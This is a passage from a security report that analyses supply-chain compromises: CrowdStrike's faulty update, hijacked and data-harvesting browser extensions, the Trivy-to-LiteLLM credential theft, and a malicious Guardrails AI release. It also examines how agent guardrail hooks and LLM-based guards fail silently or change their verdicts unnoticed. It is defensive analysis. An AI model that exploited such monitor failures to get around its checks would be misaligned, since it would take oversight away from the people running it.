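Checking where an update came from can't catch the vendor's own mistakes, so the vendor has to limit how many machines a bad update reaches. In a staged release, the vendor first sends the update to a small "canary" group, often its own computers. It watches for crashes, slow performance or many false alarms, then either sends the update to a larger group or withdraws it.

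This would have worked very well on 19 July. If CrowdStrike had started with one percent of the machines that eventually crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. Crashes are easy to count, and these happened quickly.

Malware may stay hidden for much longer. Some versions of GuptiMiner loaded their next component only in January, July or November, so they could have passed through every stage of a normal release before doing anything visible. An attacker who controls the update server might also bypass the vendor's release stages. The January eScan file reached only the customers of one regional cluster because of where the attackers got in, not because of a staged release.

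Customers who control when an update installs can try it on a few unimportant machines before installing it on the rest. Large companies can do this, but most home users have no spare machines and nobody to run the tests. Customers who wait instead of testing rely on others to install the update first and report any trouble.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. But computers that kept crashing couldn't reliably download the correction, and it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the sensors to come back online. eScan couldn't deliver a fix through its normal updates either, because the malware had blocked them, so customers had to get a repair tool from technical support.

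In both cases the bad update also blocked the usual way to deliver a fix. A more robust product would keep its last working version on the machine and return to it after repeated failures, without needing a network connection or the component that broke. This would not reliably work against malware, which can delete or alter the saved copy.

### How much speed is worth

Security vendors have good reasons to send updates quickly and automatically. Attackers constantly change their methods, and CrowdStrike argues that regular content updates let its products adapt. The Witty worm appeared one day after the fix for the flaw it exploited, so a fix delayed by a week would have come too late for its victims. If Milánek and Rubín are right about the later GuptiMiner infections, some eScan customers remained exposed because they hadn't received the safer version.

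These arguments are strongest when an attack is already spreading. CrowdStrike's July update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and customers would probably have lost little by getting it a few hours later. Staging most updates over several hours therefore seems well worth the delay. A vendor might still want a faster route for emergencies, but people working in a hurry are more likely to make mistakes.

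AI has increased the pressure to patch software quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a run of failures in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. According to the report, AI tools are finding more vulnerabilities, and organisations can cause new faults as they rush to patch them before attackers can use them.

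Hurried patching is a plausible explanation for some of the outages, but not for the whole series. The US government saw "zero" indication that the failures were linked or deliberate. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching, so the risk is real, though nobody has shown how often this happens.

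### New rules for an agent guard

Guardrail plugins also have a program and a set of rules, and changing the rules can matter as much as changing the program. For example, a new Sage rule that matched too many commands could stop agents from working on every machine that received it, while one that matched too few could let dangerous commands through unnoticed.

A rule that crashes the guard might also go unnoticed. CrowdStrike's customers could see that their computers had crashed, but when a hook in Claude Code crashes, the action it was meant to check usually goes ahead. A vendor that watched only for complaints about blocked work might conclude that a broken rule update had gone smoothly. It would also need to test after every rule change that the guard still blocks the actions it should.

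The line between code and content is even less clear when the guard is a language model. Its rules may be ordinary sentences in a prompt, and changing one sentence can affect how it judges many actions. The vendor could also replace the model, which might change the guard's verdicts without altering any file on the user's machine.

Pinning a plugin to a commit hash therefore freezes the files in that snapshot, but not any rules, reputation scores or model verdicts that the plugin fetches while it runs. The plugin's behavior can still change, which users may not expect. Similarly, in July 2024, CrowdStrike customers who ran older sensor versions as a precaution still received the faulty content update.

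## Cyberhaven and Urban VPN: browser extensions installed for protection

Browser extensions also update themselves, and a new version can behave quite differently from the one the user agreed to install. An extension is a small program that adds features to a browser such as Chrome or Microsoft Edge. Many people install extensions for protection, for example to block ads or hide their location. In December 2024, an attacker published a malicious version of an extension from Cyberhaven, a company that helps businesses stop their data from leaking. A year later, researchers found that Urban VPN, a free privacy extension, was collecting its users' conversations with AI chatbots through code that its own publisher had added.

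### One permission for every later version

When someone installs an extension, Chrome warns them about the access it requests. One of the broadest permissions lets an extension read and change the user's data on all websites. With it, an extension can read emails, bank statements and chatbot conversations as they appear on the page, and passwords as the user types them. Encryption doesn't help, because the browser has already decrypted the page. Many extensions can also read cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise someone who has logged in. A thief with the right cookie can often get into an account without the password.

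Some protective extensions need this much access. The Record describes Cyberhaven's extension as the company's main tool for monitoring and blocking leaks. The extension does this by tracking data sent through email, AI tools and web applications, so it has to read that data.

Chrome and Edge install new versions of an extension automatically, and each version keeps the permissions the user granted earlier. If a new version requests access that requires a new warning, Chrome turns the extension off until the user agrees. But an extension that can already read every website rarely needs more access. Its publisher, or anyone who gets into the publisher's account, can turn it into spyware without the user seeing a prompt.

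### Cyberhaven's lost account

Cyberhaven (2024) traced the attack to a phishing email sent to its public support address on 24 December. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and approved a request from an outside application, which let the attacker publish extensions in Cyberhaven's name. The employee had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but was not asked for an extra login check.

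In *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*, Cyberhaven's chief executive, Ting (2024), wrote that the attack had compromised the employee's "credentials". The technical analysis states that the Google credentials were safe, which fits the rest of the story better.

The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result. It passed Google's usual security review. Ting gives the times that followed, all in UTC:

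- 25 December, 01:32: the malicious code becomes active.
- 25 December, 23:54: Cyberhaven's security team detects it, and removes the malicious version within an hour.
- 26 December, 02:50: the code stops being active.
- 26 December, 10:09: Cyberhaven notifies the affected customers.

The attack therefore went unnoticed for more than 22 hours over Christmas. Once the team knew, it quickly sent out a clean version through the same automatic updates.

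The extension had more than 400,000 users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024). Only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version, and Cyberhaven didn't disclose how many did.

On the machines that Cyberhaven examined, the code looked for Facebook accounts and copied login data and details of advertising accounts. Ting's early statement also mentioned AI platforms. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reports that a tiny share of machines had received settings aimed at ChatGPT, but that the code couldn't send data while using them. An attacker more interested in company secrets could have used the same permissions to read employees' email.

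Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified over 30 other extensions that attackers might have compromised in the same campaign, with more than 2.6 million users between them. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* reports that John Tuckner, founder of the security company Secure Annex, found at least 29 such extensions going back to April 2023, 16 of them from December 2024.

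These counts may overstate the extent of hijacking. Tuckner and Wladimir Palant, a founder of Adblock Plus, found that some of the developers had added the data-gathering code themselves, using a ready-made software kit for making money from an extension.

Cyberhaven's security team now has to approve any outside application that requests access to an employee's Google account, and senior developers no longer have permanent access to publish to the store. Security staff also get a notice of each new version, which might have shortened those 22 hours considerably.

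The company also planned to host the extension itself and have its desktop software check it for tampering, partly because the store didn't let Cyberhaven sign the extension. According to Ting, the attacker never got the company's signing keys, so a store that required Cyberhaven's signature would have rejected the upload.

### Urban VPN and its "AI protection"

A VPN sends a user's traffic through another server, which hides the user's location from websites. In December 2025, Koi Security, which sells a service for finding risky extensions, published an analysis of Urban VPN Proxy's code. Version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, added a separate script for each of several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When the user opened one of these sites, the script intercepted the page's network traffic, extracted the prompts and answers, and passed them on to be sent to Urban VPN's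 servers.

Urban VPN Proxy had about six million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Edge. Koi found the same code in three more of the publisher's products: a second VPN, an ad blocker and a security tool called Urban Browser Guard. The four products had just over eight million users across both stores. All of these users were exposed, though some presumably never used a chatbot with one of the extensions installed.

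The store listing advertised "AI protection", which would warn users before they sent a chatbot personal data such as a phone number. Koi found that the extension collected conversations even with these warnings off and the VPN disconnected. Users could stop the collection only by uninstalling the extension.

Koi benefits from alarming findings, but Urban VPN's privacy policy supports the main accusation. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) quotes the version dated 25 June 2025, two weeks before the update. Urban VPN collected prompts and answers under this policy and could not "fully guarantee the removal of all sensitive or personal information". It also shared raw browsing data with BIScience, an affiliated company that Koi describes as a data broker, and disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". Koi's claim that advertisers bought the conversations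 goes a little further than the passages it quotes.

Urban VPN could argue that it had told users, though the disclosure seems weak. The new setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed, but according to Koi it presented this as part of providing protection. Anyone who had installed the extension before July never saw this screen. In the store listing, the publisher declared that it didn't sell data to third parties outside approved uses. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this kind of collection "technically disclosed".

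Urban VPN's account is missing. The company had not answered CyberInsider in December 2025, and it did not answer questions for Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol* in spring 2026. The case is still in the news. TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* covers legal trouble over the prompts, and Antipov (2026) returned to the accusations on 4 December in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*.

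Google and Microsoft had given Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge, and Google's badge is supposed to follow a review by its store team. Google removed the badge after Koi's report. All four extensions had disappeared from Chrome's store by 18 December and from Edge's by 23 December. Koi's Idan Dardikman, quoted in The Hacker News, couldn't tell whether Google had removed them or the publisher had withdrawn them.

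Urban VPN Proxy soon came back. Its Chrome Web Store listing dated the latest update to 12 January 2026, and by March the description no longer mentioned AI protection. It's unclear whether the data-collecting code is gone too. When Tom's Guide checked that spring, the privacy policy still covered AI prompts and answers.

### Which controls would have helped

Cyberhaven wanted the malicious code in its extension removed as soon as it knew about it, while Urban VPN's publisher had put malicious code in its own extension on purpose. A control that works well against a hijacker may therefore do little against a dishonest publisher.

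RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* recommends pinning extension versions. A two-day cooldown before installing each new version would also have kept the malicious Cyberhaven release off customers' machines, because Cyberhaven withdrew it after about a day. No reasonable delay would have helped with Urban VPN's update, which was available for five months before Koi exposed it.

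By contrast, company allowlists, which let employees install only approved extensions, work better against Urban VPN than against the Cyberhaven attack. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) recommended an allowlist in its advisory on that attack, but Cyberhaven's customers would all have had its extension on their lists. Few security departments would approve a free VPN that shares browsing data with a broker, but home users have no such department.

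Narrower permissions would also have worked better against Urban VPN. A VPN extension can redirect traffic without reading the pages, so Chrome could have let it do its main job without giving it access to the chats. Extra features give a publisher a reason to request more access. The Hacker News cites an anonymous researcher who accused BIScience and its partners of adding features to make collecting browsing history look necessary. Cyberhaven's extension has a much better reason for broad access. Its customers could perhaps have excluded Facebook from that access, but then an employee could have leaked a file there.

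Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, requires publishers to include all of an extension's code in the package that Google reviews. This requirement would have made little difference in either case. The Cyberhaven attacker put the malicious code in the package and downloaded only settings, such as which websites to target, which Manifest V3 allows. Urban VPN's scripts were in its package too. The format also restricts how extensions block network requests, but an extension with the right permission can still read pages.

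Store review could have caught both cases, since the code was in the packages, but missed them. A reviewer who compared Cyberhaven's new version with the old one might have noticed that it contacted an unfamiliar server. Urban VPN is harder to judge, because a protective extension may have a good reason to send data out. *Spying Chrome Extensions*, by qcontinuum, identified 287 extensions, with about 37 million users, that sent out browsing history. One was Avast's security extension, which may need the history to work, according to the report. A phishing filter that looks up every address online can send nearly the same data as spyware that records every address.

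Review therefore also has to cover what the publisher does with the data, which Google can't see in the code. Chrome's rules already banned passing user data to brokers when Koi published its report. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced stricter rules, which Google began enforcing on 1 August. An extension may now collect only data that is strictly necessary for its stated purpose, and its developer must tell users if data handling changes after installation. These rules cover almost exactly what Urban VPN did in its July 2025 update, but somebody still has to notice when a publisher breaks them. *Google quietly purged 362 shady Russian Chrome VPN extensions following TechRadar investigation* (Woodhams, 2026) reported in November that copycats were still getting through.

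### Extension stores and plugin marketplaces

Agent plugins have even fewer of these controls. Claude Code, the harness described earlier, compares with Chrome as follows:

| | Chrome extensions | Claude Code plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Google reviews extensions before publication | No central vetting, according to Kapner |
| What the user approves | Kinds of access, such as reading data on all websites | The whole plugin, sometimes with a list of its hooks and tool servers |
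| Limits on running code | The browser's sandbox and the permissions the user granted | For hooks that run commands, the limits of the user's account |
| Automatic updates | On by default | On for most official Anthropic marketplaces, off for third-party ones |

The permission prompts differ more than the table shows. A Chrome developer can request access to a single website, but a plugin developer can't request a hook that reads only one folder. A plugin update can't trigger a request for broader access either, because a hook that runs commands already has nearly full access. Pinning helps only if the harness verifies the pin, and that verification failed in the Plugin4Shell case of hijacked agent skills.

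Chrome's sandbox normally stops an extension from opening the user's files or starting other programs. It didn't protect the Facebook accounts or the chatbot conversations, because the extensions had permission to read them inside the browser. But it did limit the damage, since an attacker who had hijacked a hook instead could also have taken private keys and source code from the disk.

By default, only the operating system confines a plugin's hooks. It stops them from changing protected system files or reading other users' private folders, but almost everything worth stealing on a developer's laptop belongs to the developer.

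Users can add a boundary themselves by running the whole harness, including its plugins, in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment with access only to selected files. This takes some work to set up, and a malicious plugin could still read the project and any keys the agent needs for it.

A hook that sends each tool call to a web address is more confined, because the vendor's code never runs on the user's machine and receives only what the harness sends. These limits would have contained a hijacker fairly well, but they would do much less against a vendor that behaved like Urban VPN's publisher. Such a vendor could store and sell the text of every tool call without changing anything on the user's machine.

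## Trivy: a compromised security scanner that led to LiteLLM

An attacker who hijacks a security tool can use the keys that tool can access to hijack other software. In March 2026, attackers did this with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security. Within five days, they had also published malicious versions of tools from a second security company, Checkmarx, and of LiteLLM, a program that many AI applications use to reach language models.

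### Why a scanner can see a build's secrets

Most software companies build and publish their programs automatically. When a developer changes the code, a service such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI starts a temporary machine that fetches the code, tests it, packages it and sometimes publishes the result. Some of these steps need passwords and access keys, for example to upload the package. Companies often store these as environment variables, which every program in the same job can read.

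Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities, so developers add it to these builds. Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* describes it running in thousands of them, on every proposed change and every deployment, with access to the build's secrets. The scan usually needs few of those secrets, but Trivy gets them because it shares a job with steps that do need them, much as a hook gets the user's full permissions whether or not it needs them.

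LiteLLM gives an application a single interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and needs an access key for each. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) points out that someone who takes over LiteLLM can therefore get all of these keys. LiteLLM can also run guardrails on the requests it forwards, and these have leaked keys. LiteLLM's incident report of 18 March explained that if a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the access keys in it could be logged in readable form.

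### An incomplete clean-up

GitGuardian (2026) traces the Trivy attack to late February, when a bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured build job and stole an access token with broad privileges. The attacker used the token to publish a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began to rotate its credentials, cancelling the old passwords and keys and issuing new ones. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that this rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker still had working credentials afterwards. According to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once, so the attacker could have used an old token to copy the new ones.

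Robert (2026), an independent blogger, criticised Aqua for not explaining how many credentials its rotation had missed, or why. Robert also argues that a botched rotation is worse than none, because users believed for 18 days that the incident was over. The false reassurance did matter, but leaving every stolen key valid would hardly have been safer.

### Seventy-six moved tags

GitHub lets projects share ready-made build steps called actions. Aqua publishes trivy-action, which runs Trivy, and setup-trivy, which installs it. To use an action, developers write its name and usually a tag in their build's instructions. The build then fetches whatever code the tag points to at that moment.

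On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags in trivy-action, and all seven in setup-trivy, to malicious code. Builds that had used the same version for years now ran the malicious code without any change to their own instructions. The attacker also got Aqua's release system to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4, which became available at 18:22.

The malicious code was designed to steal credentials, such as keys for cloud services and tokens for publishing software. The real scan still ran, so developers saw normal results. A second scanner probably wouldn't have warned them either. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains that the attacker hadn't exploited a bug in Trivy, so there was no known vulnerability to find. The compromise does have a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-33634, and the US agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

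Aqua's team noticed the attack within about three hours and says it was contained at 20:38. But according to GitHub's advisory, trivy-action remained malicious until about 05:40 the next morning, nine hours later. On 22 March the attacker used a separate stolen login to publish two malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs. Some of Aqua's internal repositories also became public that day.

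Aqua thinks the attacker was probably TeamPCP, a group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. The malware contained the group's name and resembled its earlier tools, though Aqua accepts that someone else could have planted the name. TeamPCP's later campaign included a malicious release of the guardrail library Guardrails AI.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx

Like Aqua, Checkmarx sells software that finds security flaws. Attackers got into its GitHub repositories on 19 March through the Trivy compromise, according to Checkmarx (2026). Four days later, they published malicious versions of two of its editor extensions and two of its GitHub actions. One of these actions runs KICS, which scans the files that describe a company's cloud systems.

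Outsiders identified much of the damage. Kurmi (2026) describes a public report on 23 March that all the release tags of the KICS action pointed to malicious code. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, that evening the security company Sysdig reported that the second action was also malicious, and an independent researcher, Adnan Khan, tipped off Wiz about the extensions.

The first reports about the second action named only one malicious tag. Three days later, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags.

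The extensions' exposure may have lasted longer than Checkmarx reported. In its first notice to customers, Checkmarx (2026) said the exposure ended at 15:41 UTC, but Wiz wrote at 22:35 that it had reported the extensions to the extension store for removal.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's builds ran on CircleCI. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three things that contributed to the attack: all build steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, and the build used Trivy without pinning its version. A malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the publishing keys while it ran the security scan.

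Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates that scan to 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, but Aqua had withdrawn the malicious package more than four days earlier. Unless the build got an old copy from a cache, the theft more likely happened on 19 March. In that case LiteLLM had several days to cancel the stolen key, and by 22 March Aqua was already advising affected users to replace their credentials.

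On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install libraries. They uploaded 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360 (2026). Both versions stole credentials from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository, so reviewing only that code would not have revealed the attack.

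A bug in the malware crashed a machine at one company, which traced the problem to LiteLLM at about 11:48 and reported it to PyPI. Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed the attack so soon if the attackers had written better code.

FutureSearch's own report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), also describes how someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. An attacker who controls a publisher's accounts can thus interfere with the place where users look for warnings.

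PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes, from the upload until PyPI blocked downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. That must be too low, because FutureSearch discovered the malware more than an hour after the first upload, and PyPI blocked downloads after that.

### What is counted and what is estimated

The exposure windows below use figures from GitHub for Trivy, Checkmarx for its own tools, and PyPI for LiteLLM. All times are UTC.

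| Software | Malicious version available | Length |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 tags | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, all 7 tags | 19 March 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40 | 10 hours |
| Two Checkmarx editor extensions | 23 March 02:53 to 15:41 | 13 hours |
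| Two Checkmarx actions | 23 March 12:58 to 16:50 | 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 10:39 to about 13:10 | 2.5 hours |

Sources differ slightly on how many trivy-action tags were moved. Aqua and GitHub give 76 of 77, though Aqua's account also includes a count of 75 from the security company Socket. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), written the day after the attack, gives 75 of 76.

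PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The number of victims is a different figure, because an automated build can download the same package many times a day and some machines would have had little worth stealing. PyPI compared the download count with LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week, and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installs fetched whatever version was newest.

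Accounts of the attack also cite much larger figures, which reflect LiteLLM's general popularity and include downloads of clean versions. NetSPI gives 95 million downloads in a month, and Trend Micro gives 3.4 million in one day.

It's even harder to say how many organisations lost credentials through Trivy, because Aqua has no full list of its users. One analysis of 767 public repositories, summarised on daily.dev, found that 45 had run the malicious code in their builds and that five had exposed keys their owners had added themselves. Private repositories may well differ, so these figures don't give a total. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* claims in its headline that the compromise exposed credentials at thousands of organisations. This is possible for such a widely used scanner, but it's an estimate.

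In early April, Checkmarx said it had no evidence that the malicious versions of its tools had sent out any customer's data. But it also said it couldn't see into its customers' builds, so this is only weak evidence that no data was stolen.

### What the companies changed

Aqua deleted the malicious releases and began moving away from long-lived tokens. In its closing statement, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), the Trivy team apologised for failing to protect the project's supply chain. The team has since cancelled all its earlier credentials, tightened access and rebuilt its release process, and outside auditors have reviewed the result.

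Aqua says the attack didn't affect its commercial products. Those products use a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one and takes in changes only after a security review, which amounts to a cooldown. Robert wanted an outside audit of that separation before trusting it.

Checkmarx also rotated its credentials in March and also missed some. On 22 April, attackers used cached credentials to publish malicious versions of its KICS image, both editor extensions and an action. Three days later, criminals published data they had taken from its repositories on 30 March. On 9 May, a malicious version of its plugin for Jenkins, another build system, appeared and stayed available for about 31 hours. Checkmarx thinks access gained in March made this possible too. It has now replaced long-lived credentials with stronger methods.

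LiteLLM stopped all releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version from a new build system. Security scans now run in a separate environment, and releases are managed in a separate repository. The company also pinned the GitHub Actions it uses and planned to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages.

These changes didn't prevent a second compromise. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which again stole credentials. LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls to do this. As with CrowdStrike's faulty update, checking where the release came from wouldn't have exposed the problem.

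### Which control would have broken the chain

A complete rotation of Aqua's credentials in early March would have stopped the attack earliest. If Aqua had cancelled every exposed credential before the attacker could copy the replacements, the attacker would probably not have been able to move the tags or publish 0.69.4, and would have had no route from Trivy to Checkmarx or LiteLLM. But only Aqua could do this, and its users had no way to check that it had. A complete rotation also requires a company to know about every key an intruder might have seen, including those in caches and rarely used accounts. Two security companies failed to complete a rotation within weeks of each other, so relying on every publisher to get it right would be unwise.

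Pinning trivy-action to a commit hash would have protected most of its users, but GitHub's advisory describes an exception. Until April 2025, trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by tag, so a build pinned to a commit from before then got a clean trivy-action that could still fetch a malicious setup-trivy. Pins therefore have to cover everything the pinned code downloads, and the installer has to verify them.

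If Snyk is right, LiteLLM's build installed Trivy as an ordinary package, so the moved tags didn't affect it. Pinning Trivy to an earlier release, such as 0.69.3, would have kept out 0.69.4. So would a three-day cooldown on new releases, the example PyPI gives, which would also have protected LiteLLM's own users from the two malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown wouldn't necessarily have helped with the moved tags, because they still looked like releases from years earlier.

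GitHub can also lock a release so that nobody can move its tag. Aqua turned this on in early March, and GitHub credits it with protecting 0.35.0, the only trivy-action tag the attacker didn't move. Aqua's account also gives a different explanation, that the attacker left the latest release alone to avoid attention. The other tags showed GitHub's "Immutable" badge while pointing to malicious code, possibly because the attacker had locked them after moving them. A lock preserves whatever code is there at the time, so the badge is no substitute for a hash that someone has checked.

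Pins delay security fixes, and that delay may be getting more dangerous. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. It plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them.

Short-lived publishing credentials would have made a key stolen on 19 March useless by 24 March. PyPI offers these through Trusted Publishing, which gives an approved build a temporary key for each release. When PyPI published its report, Trusted Publishing supported GitHub and three other services but not CircleCI, so LiteLLM would have had to publish from another service to use it. LiteLLM has since switched to publishing through GitHub.

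A stolen temporary key works until it expires. CircleCI's *Reminder* (2026) describes a customer whose build ran the malicious Trivy. The malware stole a temporary key to the customer's Amazon cloud account, and someone used it to get in. Temporary keys also don't help much when the attacker controls the release system that requests them, as in LiteLLM's October compromise.

The most dependable single control for LiteLLM in March would have been to keep its publishing keys out of the scanning job. The malicious Trivy could then have run without finding anything that let the attackers publish LiteLLM. This wouldn't have depended on Aqua cleaning up properly or on LiteLLM picking a safe version of Trivy. But it wouldn't have protected Aqua, and a hijacked scanner could still have copied the source code it was checking. Some scans also need their own login, for example to fetch private packages.

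To be separate, the scan has to run on a different machine or in an isolated environment, because the malware searched well beyond the folder Trivy was supposed to scan. This is easier to arrange in an automated build than on a developer's laptop, where the keys are usually all in one account. The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 also ran on laptops, and installed itself there so that it could keep running. Guardrail plugins normally run on developers' laptops too, so keeping the keys for publishing out of the agent's session gives a hijacked plugin less to steal, though it could still look for keys stored on the disk.

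## Guardrails AI: a malicious release of a guardrail library

On 11 May 2026, seven weeks after the LiteLLM attack, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library that developers use to check what language models write. The version was available for about two hours and delivered the attacker's code into applications the library was supposed to protect. Researchers linked the release to TeamPCP, the group Aqua suspected in the Trivy attack.

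### A guard inside the application

A company with a customer-service chatbot might want to stop it from giving out private data, or make sure its answers follow a certain format. Developers can do this with guardrails-ai, a library that runs checks called validators on the model's text. Some validators come from a catalogue called Guardrails Hub.

An application imports the library, and Python runs the library's code as part of that application. No agent harness loads it, so it isn't a guardrail plugin. A Claude Code hook that runs a command starts as a separate program, whereas an imported library shares the application's memory, so it can read the application's conversations and language model keys.

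Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, notes that the malicious code had the privileges of whatever process installed or imported it. Those privileges could be considerable because the library is common in development environments, automated builds and cloud systems, often with access keys available, according to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*.

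### Two hours on PyPI

CIRCL's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory. The maintainers wrote that the release happened at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, and that researchers identified it within about two hours, after which PyPI quarantined the project. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) supports this timeline, reporting the quarantine at about 03:05 UTC, roughly two hours after the release.

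The maintainers count anyone who installed version 0.10.1 on 11 May as affected. That date is correct in California, but in UTC, which many servers use for their logs, the release came out at about 01:00 on 12 May. An administrator who searched those logs only for 11 May would have missed any installation of it.

The attacker had added 15 lines to the file that Python runs when an application imports the library. On Linux, this code downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it, but it did nothing on Macs or Windows machines. Installing the package without importing it didn't trigger the code, so a scanner that only test-installs packages would not have detected anything suspicious, as SafeDep points out.

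The maintainers told users to go back to version 0.10.0 and to treat any machine that had installed 0.10.1 as potentially compromised. They also told users to replace every credential accessible from that machine and to check their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they didn't recognise. By 5 June a safe newer version, 0.10.2, was also available, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which runs a public vulnerability database.

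Guardrails AI, the company behind the library, also announced that it would cancel all customer keys for Guardrails Hub and for Snowglobe, another of its services, at 2 p.m. Pacific time on 13 May. The delay gave customers time to switch keys without an interruption, but any key an attacker had copied would have kept working for up to 44 hours after the release unless its owner replaced it sooner.

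The quarantine made it harder to go back to 0.10.0, because PyPI blocks every version of a quarantined project. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that PyPI's developers considered blocking single releases but put this off because they expected cases like this one, where an established project has one bad release, to be rare.

During the quarantine, the maintainers sent users to GitHub for the copy tagged v0.10.0, which they described as clean. There is no sign that it wasn't. A commit hash would have been safer to recommend, because an attacker had just used a stolen token in the company's GitHub organisation and, as Trivy's users had learned in March, a tag can be moved to a different commit.

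### One stolen token

According to the maintainers' longer account, which Gurucul summarises, the attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub access token to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. This exposed deployment secrets stored there, which the attacker used to publish version 0.10.1 on PyPI. It remains unclear how the attacker got the token.

SafeDep didn't know where the publishing credentials came from, but found that the attacker didn't trigger the project's release workflow. The two accounts are consistent if the attacker used other workflows to get the secrets and then uploaded the package directly, as in the LiteLLM attack.

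Some advisory databases are less reliable on this attack. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists two entries for the malware. One repeats the maintainers' account. The other dates the attack to 19 May and attributes it to a compromised account on npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. It also describes a wave of attacks on charting software and advises users to clear their npm cache, which makes little sense for a Python library. This text probably describes a different attack. PyPI had quarantined guardrails-ai a week before 19 May, and the maintainers' account is much more plausible.

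OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) contains a different error. It marks every version up to 0.10.1 as affected, although its own description recommends 0.10.0 as safe. A company whose scanner relied on that entry could have followed the maintainers' advice and still received a critical warning.

Attackers had tried before to steal package-publishing secrets from GitHub. PyPI (2025) described a campaign in which attackers altered workflows in many repositories to send PyPI tokens to their own servers. They obtained some tokens but don't appear to have used them on PyPI, and PyPI cancelled the affected tokens.

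Trusted Publishing, which replaces stored keys with temporary ones, would have left no long-lived PyPI key for the Guardrails AI attacker to find, but it might not have stopped the attack. In the same campaign, attackers got malicious code into a build at TanStack, a group of JavaScript projects. According to JFrog, a software security company, that code took the build's identity data from memory and exchanged it for temporary publishing credentials. The packages published this way carried valid records of where they had been built.

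Pinning the library to 0.10.0 would have protected users from this attack. So would a one-day cooldown on new releases, which would also have protected users from the LiteLLM attack. JFrog, which sells a product that delays new packages, reports that researchers flagged every malicious package in the campaign in less than 24 hours.

### What the company's logs can show

The advisory doesn't rule out theft of user data. The maintainers had seen no requests to their infrastructure from version 0.10.1, and their logs contained "no evidence of user data exfiltration through our systems". But the malicious code contacted the attacker's server, not the company's. It could have stolen data from a user's machine without sending it through Guardrails AI's systems, and the company's logs wouldn't have recorded the theft.

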